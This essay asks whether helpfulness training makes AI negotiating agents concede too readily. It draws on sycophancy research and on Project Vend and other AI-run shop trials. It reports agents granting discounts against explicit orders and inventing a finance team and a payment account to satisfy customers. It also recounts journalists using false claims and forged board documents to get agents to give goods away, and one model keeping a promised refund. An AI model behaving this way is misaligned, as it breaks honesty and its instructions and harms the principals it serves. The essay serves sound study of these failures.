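# Does training AI models to be helpful make them concede too easily to other AI agents?

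## How assistants are trained to please, and what conceding too much means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending messages, looking things up, setting prices or placing orders. Some companies now use agents to buy, sell and bargain. Such an agent works for a person or firm, called its principal, and deals with a counterparty, whose interests it is not there to serve. The counterparty may be a human customer or another AI agent. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, count more than 150 organisations that have adopted A2A, a protocol Google announced in 2025 that lets agents delegate to and negotiate with one another.

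Many of these agents run on the same models as chat assistants, which developers train to be helpful to whoever is typing. A model that has learned to please may therefore concede too readily to the other side of a deal. Project Vend, Anthropic's 2025 trial of a Claude model running a small office shop, did much to raise this suspicion. Judging this causal hypothesis requires some knowledge of what the training rewards and a way to tell when an agent has conceded too much.

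### What the training rewards

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, tune it on human preferences, and increasingly train it on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The preference stage, whose best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is mainly suspected of teaching assistants to please.

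RLHF starts from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Next the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kinds of answer that score well. Since the score is only a stand-in for what people want, an assistant that chased it without limit would end up exploiting its flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

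maximise: average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the model it started from, but leaves training less room to increase the reward.

Neither formula contains a term for truth. If raters tend to pick the answer that sides with the user, agreement earns a higher r and training makes it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work through the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the starting model would agree 20% of the time and correct the user 80% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more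 than every correcting one. With β = 1 the trained model agrees about 40% of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 65%. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the assistant. If correcting answers score higher instead, training makes the model agree less. If the starting model almost never agrees with the error, there is little agreement to amplify.

### The evidence on sycophancy

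*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined what human raters prefer, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

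Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to, even when this makes its answers less accurate or its judgment worse. All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested showed it. In the most blatant case, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it.

More recent reward models also favor agreement on many prompts. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user had made an error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

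Preference tuning is only part of the cause, though. Sharma and colleagues saw some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later tracked sycophancy across 13 saved versions of openly available models, from base model to release, and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already shifted towards a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"), and shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. But they rarely dropped an answer they had already given after a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every post-trained version did so more often than its base. In one family, Tülu 3, this second behaviour was worst straight after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference tuning reduced it.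 These results count against blaming RLHF alone, though they still implicate post-training as a whole. The models were small by current standards (mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters) and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

Larger and newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, which matters because most bargaining happens then. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight.

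Traditional preference tuning scores a single response to a single prompt, without counting what happens afterwards (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). A rater who approves of a gracious reply to a customer never sees the shop's accounts. Newer training for agents scores a longer series of actions by how the task turns out, so it could in principle teach a model what a discount costs. An agent may well have had both kinds of training.

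### Dividing a surplus

Suppose a seller paid $40 for an item and will not sell at a loss, and a buyer will pay at most $80. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The $40 difference is the surplus, and the agreed price determines how they split it. The seller's share is the agreed price minus the seller's reservation price, divided by the surplus.

| Price | Seller's gain | Seller's share | Buyer's gain | Buyer's share |
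|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | 25% | $30 | 75% |
| $60 | $20 | 50% | $20 | 50% |
| $70 | $30 | 75% | $10 | 25% |

Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and every dollar off the price goes from the seller to the buyer. At $35, the seller is $5 worse off than with no deal and should have refused. The usual minimum test of a bargain, which Albayaydh and Zhao apply to AI agents, is that each party does at least as well as it would have done with no deal. This test is easy to pass, since even a seller who accepts $41 meets it.

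Neither side normally knows the other's limit, so they feel their way to a price by trading offers. A concession is a move that gives the counterparty better terms than one's own last offer. Measuring it takes only subtraction, round by round:

| Round | Seller asks | Seller concedes | Buyer offers | Buyer concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $76 | – | $48 | – |
| 2 | $70 | $6 | $50 | $2 |
| 3 | $60 | $10 | $52 | $2 |
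| 4 | $54 | $6 | accepts $54 | $2 |

The seller has come down $22 and the buyer has come up $6. The third round hurt the seller most, because the seller gave away $10, a quarter of the whole surplus, after the buyer moved $2. At $54 the seller keeps 35% of the surplus. Expressing concessions as fractions of the surplus lets us compare a haggle over a lamp with a haggle over a car.

We can't tell from the table whether this seller was too soft. If the buyer was about to leave for another shop, the concessions were worth making, because a gain of $14 is better than no gain. Concessiveness here means a tendency to concede more, or sooner, than serves the principal. To detect it, we have to estimate what a firmer seller would have got from the same buyer. This is easier in experiments, because researchers can set both reservation prices and run the same bargain many times with different agents.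 In a real shop, only the customer knows their limit, so it is hard to tell whether a low price was a mistake or the only price at which the item would have sold.

### Three ways to give too much away

People tend to use "soft" for several agent behaviours that are worth distinguishing. Suppose the same seller is an AI agent that has listed the item at $70.

Over-accommodation means giving discounts and gifts that the customer has done nothing to earn, and it can happen without any bargaining. For example, a customer mentions that she comes in often and asks for a discount, and the seller's agent takes off 20% and adds a free mug. She hasn't threatened to leave or offered anything in return, but the seller's gain has dropped from $30 to $16, not counting the mug.

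Another customer writes that the owner promised him half price. The owner made no such promise, but the agent does not check and charges $35, which is below cost. The agent's mistake is believing a false claim rather than being too generous, since $35 would have been the right price if the promise had been real. An agent that otherwise bargains hard could make the same mistake.

The table of offers may show a seller conceding too easily on price. The seller knows its costs, has been told nothing untrue and gives no gifts, yet it lowers its price by $22 while the buyer raises its offer by only $6.

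Each problem needs its own measure, because a shop's total losses would mix all of them and not show a particular cause. For over-accommodation, one can compare the prices charged with the prices posted and check what the shop got for the difference. For false claims, the natural measure is how often the agent acts on statements that the experimenter knows are untrue. For price concessions, it is the share of the surplus and the size and timing of each step down.

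Gullibility and easy concessions may well have different causes. Believing a customer's story looks somewhat like the deference to claims in a prompt that Yao and colleagues found in base models. Cutting a price because the customer says "that's too much" looks more like abandoning an answer after a bare objection, which they traced to post-training. If these comparisons hold, post-training would be more to blame for easy concessions than for gullibility. But they may not hold, because lowering a price differs from changing an answer to a quiz question, and the experiments involved no bargaining.

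### Yielding to a user and yielding to a counterparty

Lambert describes three traditional roles in the chat training format: a system message that holds standing instructions, a user who types, and an assistant that replies. In ordinary chat the user is also the principal, or close to it. If she wants a shorter letter, the assistant's job is to give way and shorten it. When the assistant gives way wrongly, for instance by praising a weak business plan, it usually harms the same person it has pleased.

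When an agent sells for a shop, the person it talks to is no longer the person it works for. It talks to the customer, while the owner may be present only through a system message written days earlier. If the owner says "Make it $50", the agent should follow the instruction, but the same words from a customer are a bid. An agent that treats the bid as an instruction moves $20 from the owner to the customer. The customer leaves satisfied, which a rater would ordinarily take as a sign of good service, but that satisfaction no longer shows that the agent has served the owner.

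An AI agent can receive a rival's offer in the same format as a request from the person it was trained to help. In the sample code that Albayaydh and Zhao published for their bargaining experiments, the program records each agent's message in the other agent's history under the role "user". Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training for agreeableness gives an agent a "structural incentive to concede prematurely", a possible explanation for early concessions that is distinct from poor reasoning. None of their experiments tested this explanation.

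A system message can state whom the model represents and the lowest price it may accept, and a capable model may follow those instructions however the other side's messages are labeled. For helpfulness training to cause a model to concede too much, a habit learned with users has to carry over to a counterparty and persist despite those instructions.

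## The view that helpfulness training causes the concessions

One explanation for why an agent gives too much away is that its developers rewarded it during post-training for satisfying whoever was typing, and it continues to do this with customers. On this view, the concessions don't come from any particular weakness at business.

### From pleasing users to pleasing customers

The argument starts with preference data, which usually leaves out everyone but the user. A standard comparison shows a conversation between one user and one assistant. The rater either plays the user or judges on the user's behalf, so the assistant's score depends on how much the user's side likes the reply. Nobody rates the reply on behalf of an absent third party, such as a shop owner, because most of these conversations don't involve one.

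In ordinary chat, a habit of giving people what they ask for does little harm, because the user is usually also the model's principal, the party it works for. A model with this habit would score as well there as one that had learned to serve its principal. The two habits lead to different behaviour only when a request comes from someone other than the principal. If training contains few such cases, it does little to determine which habit the model learns.

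Take the regular customer from the earlier example, whose 20% discount cost the shop $14, and assume that she would have paid the full price. Suppose raters score agreeing one point above a polite refusal. A reward that also counted the owner's interest would look like this:

total reward = r + λ × (the owner's gain in dollars)

Here r is the rater's score and λ is how many points a dollar of the owner's money is worth. Refusing would earn the higher total whenever λ is above 1/14, or about 0.07 points per dollar. Traditional preference data in effect set λ to zero, so agreeing earns the higher total however much the discount costs the owner.

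When the model is deployed as a shop's agent, the customer's messages arrive where the user's messages did in training. The model has had much more practice at satisfying the person who is typing than at disappointing that person for the sake of someone outside the conversation.

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops described below, lean towards this view. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson said that they wanted their first shop agent to act like an entrepreneur. When someone asked it to stock an item, it was supposed to consider whether, say, five other people wanted it too. Instead, it fetched whatever anyone asked for, as an assistant would. They later added an AI manager with strict orders to put profit first, but it softened after hours of talking with the shop agent. Petersson hypothesised that "deep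 down they are still helpful assistants".

The claim about the data is the hardest part of the argument to check. Developers can write training prompts in which the assistant works for a shop and the user is a customer, and a rater who knows this may well prefer a polite refusal. Companies publish little about their current preference data, so outsiders cannot tell how common such prompts are. The argument can still hold if these prompts are too rare to outweigh the ordinary ones.

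### Project Vend, phase one

Much of the evidence for this view comes from one small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without its knowledge, posed as its wholesalers. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that it should generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

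Claudius was clearly too accommodating. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

The shop's net worth fell most steeply because Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost.

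Even so, the cubes are weaker evidence for this view than the discount codes. Careless pricing can lose money even when it isn't biased towards low prices. Suppose an item costs the shop $40, customers will pay up to $50, and an agent that hasn't checked the cost quotes $35 half the time and $55 the other half. Its average quote is $45, which would earn $5 a sale if customers accepted every quote. But they buy only at $35, so the shop loses $5 on every sale. Guesswork like this could explain the losses on the cubes, but it doesn't explain the discount codes, where Claudius lowered a price because someone asked.

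The staff discount is harder to interpret. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An agent that agrees with whoever spoke last would behave this way, but so would an agent with a poor memory, and Anthropic reported that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

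Claudius refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. This fits the view quite well, because developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and a request for a discount isn't dangerous. Another refusal fits the view badly. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, although agreeing would have pleased the customer and made money.

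Andon Labs had earlier run agents in a simulated vending business, and according to Backlund, the first office shop reused almost all of the same code. The simulated businesses did far better. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reported that an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93, against $844.05 for a human who played the same simulation. Petersson told PYMNTS that the biggest reason for the difference was that human customers could interact with the agent in the real shop. If he is right, the trouble began when people could ask the agent for things, as one would expect of a model trained to grant requests. But the comparison is loose, because the office shop also used a different model and operated in messier conditions.

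No human ran the office shop, so we don't know how a person would have handled a month of colleagues asking for favours. The customers also worked for the company running the trial, so an agent might reasonably have taken some of their remarks as guidance from that company.

### Seven machines and $50,000 of store credit

Andon Labs later installed similar machines at other AI and technology companies. By August 2025, according to its *Safety Report* (2025), it had seven of them, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, and had used six language models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

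"All our agents are very sycophantic," the company wrote, adding that developers had clearly trained the models to be helpful chatbots, not to run a business. It said the agents commonly gave overly optimistic price estimates and offered discounts after explicit instructions not to. The discounts matter for the causal argument because phase one left open the possibility that Claudius gave them because nobody had told it to hold its prices, whereas these agents had been told. In its report, the company doesn't say how often they disobeyed.

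In its most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a Happy Hour and offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When the customer told it to do the math correctly, it answered that he was absolutely right and offered him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000.

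During the same Happy Hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own later count, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. Someone then asked whether the promotion was financially viable, and the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, then cancelled the orders.

In this episode, a customer had asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score for the customer in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to those scores than to profit. This detail fits the helpfulness view especially well. But eagerness to please can't fully explain selling a truck for a dollar, and Andon Labs thought the episode also showed a lack of basic judgment.

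The company also found a partial remedy. When its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent of its profit goal and asked it to consider whether a plan was feasible, the reminder effectively countered the stream of requests. Since a reminder gives an agent no new tools, this suggests that the agents could have been firmer all along and were favouring the customer. It also suggests that this tendency depends a good deal on what the agent has heard recently, which we would not expect of a deeply trained habit.

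Eagerness to please was not limited to Claude. When asked who made sure its prices were fair, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, described a pricing and finance team of four that did not exist, and when pressed it supplied their names. Andon Labs wrote that practically all the deception it had found involved an agent making something up to satisfy a customer. Different developers post-train their assistants in broadly the same way, so a shared fault is some evidence that post-training causes it. However, the report's detailed examples of agents giving away money all come from Claude Sonnet 4.

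### Project Vend, phase two

The second phase of the office shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with revised instructions, new tools and new procedures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claudius became much better at trading with people who dealt in good faith. It found goods reliably, set prices that left a margin and completed its sales. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the profit chart shows a profit every week from October 2025.

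Anthropic had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation, so the improvement is evidence against any claim that an assistant trained to be helpful is bound to ruin a shop. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge, because the newer models had also been through different post-training. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may be due to fewer requests.

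Many of those who kept trying moved on to other tricks. When the shop held a vote on a name for its new AI manager, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without any evidence. The name then became "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. Petersson told Latent Space that another participant persuaded Claudius that the head of Apple had pledged the votes of every Apple employee, which gained his suggestion 164,000 votes.

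Anthropic attributed such episodes to the same eagerness to please that it had seen in phase one, but they may have a different source. In this case, Claudius accepted a false claim without giving away any money, which could be due more to the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models than to post-training.

The onion contract is also ambiguous evidence for this view. A product engineer asked whether the shop would consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor the AI manager saw a problem. The manager called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At $1 a pound the shop would have owed $140, and the proposed terms included no fee for carrying that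 risk. The manager dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The agents welcomed a customer's proposal with very little thought about what it might cost, but many human shopkeepers would not have known about the law either.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic also wanted people outside the company to attack the shop, so in November 2025 it lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal, whose journalists tried for three weeks to break it. To Vima reprinted the account by Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine.

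The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one. With only a handful of people in the Slack channel, it stuck to its rules. Then the paper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" meant to last a day. Another said it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and told it to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

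After a week, Anthropic switched to a second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices and special orders. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet past came back with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation meant to spread fun among the staff. She also presented minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed it, gave in, and made everything free again.

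Much of this tests gullibility, but the Soviet episode is closer to what the helpfulness view describes, because the agent held out at first and gave way under sustained pressure from someone it was talking to. That matches the finding in *FIGS* that nearly all sycophantic failures come after the first reply. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may instead have lost track of its goals and rules as its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) filled up. Under both explanations, an agent would weaken as a conversation gets longer, so we can't tell from the newsroom trial which is right. Anthropic's Logan Graham also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the versions the company offers its users.

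### Luna, Mona and Vendo

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses. In April it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an AI agent called Luna. In its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company said that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and dealings with customers and suppliers.

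Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a newspaper's report from September, described the store as having no customers and losing money fast. A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that the model's running fees equalled or exceeded the takings on many days.

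These losses don't belong in the case against helpfulness training, because a shop with almost no customers has almost nobody to make concessions to. Some of the agents' known mistakes also have no connection with pleasing people. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relayed one example from Andon Labs, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

Luna may have been soft on its staff. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and its delay sounds more like forgetfulness than kindness. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and that someone had to tell it to look the policy up.

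The vending machines seem to have improved a great deal. Petersson told Fortune that the one at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he said, he didn't think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Before the interview, about 25 Fortune journalists had tried to break a newer agent, Vendo, which bought supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms and marijuana. One editor then forged a letter on hotel letterhead to make the request look official, and Vendo rejected that too.

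Vendo was apparently refusing requests for forbidden goods, which Claudius had already done in its first month. Vendo's refusal may therefore be less of an advance than it seems, coming only months after a forged document brought down the newsroom shop. The test did not show whether Vendo would have turned down a polite request for a discount.

### What Anthropic said about the cause

Anthropic has offered this explanation tentatively. In its report on phase one, it "speculated" that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had left it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests", such as requests for discounts. It gave this as an example of mistakes that called for better scaffolding, and expected that stronger prompts and structured reflection on the business could help in the near term. It went a little further in its report on phase two, where it suspected that many of the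 models' problems "stemmed from their training to be helpful", and that they therefore made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Readers have sometimes mistaken these speculations and suspicions for conclusions. The Decoder, for example, reported that Anthropic had "concluded" that training models to be helpful can hinder agents in business.

Anthropic did not test this idea in either phase. A test would compare models that differ as little as possible except in their helpfulness training, and would give them the same tools, instructions and customers. Between the two phases, Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and procedures, and added a manager. Agents told to make a profit gave away goods and money when people asked, sometimes against direct orders, but the trials don't show whether the same agents would have been firmer with different training.

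### Predictions that could separate this view from its rivals

If helpfulness training is the cause, we should expect four results that the rival explanations give us less reason to expect.

1. Agents should yield to AI counterparties as they do to people. A habit of pleasing whoever sends the messages should not depend on who that is. The shops tell us little about this, because almost all their customers were people, many of whom were trying to trick the agent for fun. The most useful case would be a clumsy AI buyer that simply asks for a lower price. An agent that lacks skill should still hold its own against a weak opponent, while an agent trained to please should give way.

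2. Base models should yield less than the assistants that developers make from them. If missing ability were the cause, a base model should do at least as badly, since post-training also makes models better at following instructions. If the agent's goal were the cause, the two should behave much alike when given the same goal. The comparison is awkward to run, because a base model that receives a customer's message may just continue the text. Researchers can get around this by comparing versions saved at successive stages of post-training, as Yao and colleagues did with quiz questions.

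3. More capable models should go on yielding, as long as developers keep training them to be helpful in the same way. If the cause is missing ability, the problem should fade as models improve. The progress of the vending machines favours the second expectation. So does a story that Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space about Claude Opus 4.6, which in a simulation promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. But Petersson linked the newer models' less obliging manner to changes in reinforcement learning. If the training changed along with the ability, a firmer model is not evidence against the helpfulness view.

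4. Training that rewards profit should reduce yielding, even with the same tools and instructions. Anthropic raised the possibility of such training in its first report, as a longer-term remedy. Higher profits alone would not settle the question, because a model might earn them by learning to look up its costs. The thing to look for is an agent that already knows its costs and stops granting discounts it used to grant. If accommodating customers is often sound business, as another rival explanation holds, then training for profit should leave much of the generosity in place.

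## The view that missing ability and tools cause the concessions

An agent with no special tendency to please can still give too much away and lose its principal money if it cannot see what its stock cost, forgets what it promised last week, or never asks for anything in return for a discount. On this view, better tools and more capable models should solve the problem without any change to helpfulness training.

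Anthropic leaned toward this view after phase one of Project Vend. It thought many of Claudius's mistakes were "very likely" the result of too little scaffolding (the prompts, tools, memory and procedures around a model), and only "speculated" that helpfulness training contributed.

### Mistakes that pleased nobody

Some of Claudius's mistakes didn't benefit customers. When a customer offered $100 for a $15 six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. Perhaps it never looked up the price, or failed to connect the offer with its goal of making a profit.

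Claudius also charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. When a customer pointed this out, Claudius changed nothing, although agreeing would have pleased the customer. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. This looks like a factual error that helped neither side, but the case is less clear than the Irn-Bru one. Andon Labs later found its agents inventing things to satisfy customers, and a made-up account satisfies a customer who asks where to send the money.

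These failures show that Claudius lacked business ability, but an agent can be both inept and too eager to please. If a lack of ability caused the discounts, they should disappear once the agent has the information and procedures it was missing.

### What better tools changed

In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius many of the tools a shopkeeper would expect. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, and customer-management software tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Claudius could also check prices and delivery times in a web browser, set itself reminders, and collect payment before ordering anything.

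According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a new procedure in Claudius's prompts that made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. In phase one, it had answered these requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, its prices tended to go up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic.

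The price check remedies losses that come from guesswork, such as those on the metal cubes. An agent that has to look up an item's $40 cost before quoting a price might ask $55, even if it is as friendly to customers as before. A second agent, which made branded goods, sold some tungsten cubes at a profit, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought. But the newer models may also explain some of the improvement.

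### Blocking a discount without removing the tendency

Now suppose the customer says that $55 is too much. The price check doesn't stop the agent from dropping to $42. The owner could program the checkout to reject any price below $50. The shop would then never sell the item for less, so its accounts would look the same as if the agent had become firmer, even though the agent might still agree to $42 in every chat.

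The behavior of Seymour Cash, the AI manager in phase two, is some evidence of which of these happened. Seymour Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. We would expect this if the new rules had blocked one way of being generous without changing the tendency to be generous.

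Other explanations are possible. A growing shop will have more refunds, and Anthropic did not report refunds per sale. The manager also ran on the same model as Claudius, so it would have shared any lack of judgment as well as any eagerness to please. A better test would be to remove the procedure and see whether the discounts came back, or to count how often the agent tried to give a discount that the software blocked.

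If a block covers every way of giving money away, it protects the owner as well as removing the agent's tendency to concede would. But its success doesn't show that the agent conceded only because it lacked a tool.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A shop agent may lack facts that would have changed its price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the agent has the facts. They had two copies of the same model bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. A score of 0 meant a deal no better than walking away, and 1 meant the agent's ideal deal. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials.

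Sellers showed no sign of benefiting from such a list, although it should let them offer fast delivery to a buyer that badly wants it, for example, and ask for another $1,000 in return. With Qwen3-235B, when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's drop is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed much the same pattern, with a gain of 0.070 for the buyer and a loss of 0.016 for the seller.

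The informed agents had understood the list, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the bargain. They then moved their offers towards those priorities without getting much in return in the same move. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way instead.

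In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price either side proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side placed on price barely predicted it. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so the correlation may not be causal, but it is what we would expect from agents that adjust only a little from the first number they see.

Cosentino and colleagues then had each agent fill in a template before every offer, listing something to concede, something to demand and a package combining the two. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed Qwen agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Unlike the price check in the shop, the template did not give the agents a fact they were missing. They could fill it in sensibly, but the two sides' packages often worked against each other. They seemed to lack the ability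 to plan a trade over several rounds.

More elaborate scaffolding can help with that. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a job offer in an exercise adapted from a business-school course. One added module tracked the negotiation and inferred the other side's preferences, and another set goals and tactics for each round. With both modules, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents raised their joint gains from 80% to 90% of the maximum. GPT-5 had less room to improve and went from 96% to 97%, while pairs of human students averaged 87%. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), adding a scratchpad for modelling the opponent raised a Qwen model's score from 20.3 to 24.5, and a more demanding method that simulated the opponent's replies added only 1.4 more. These are gains in overall bargaining performance, which can improve without the agents conceding less.

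### Capability in supply contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence that some costly concessions are calculation errors. In its experiments, a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make and would retail for $60, and only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40.

If demand averages 80 units and the buyer and seller agree on 80, the buyer can expect about $4,560 in revenue, since demand will sometimes fall short of 80. Making the goods costs $2,400, which leaves about $2,160 to divide. A payment of $3,480 would split this evenly, and with a payment above $4,560 the buyer would expect to lose money.

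Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can against the other and updates its beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. Bargainers following it would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, while the agents took 2.98. The full program comprised 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These are the results from the 2,160 in the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself:

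| Model tier | Share of possible surplus created | Average rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Both agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. An agent broke this rule in 138 cases, and in 109 of them a buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Most of the errors came from buyers because their calculation is harder: a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to work out expected sales under uncertain demand. Two older models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these deals.

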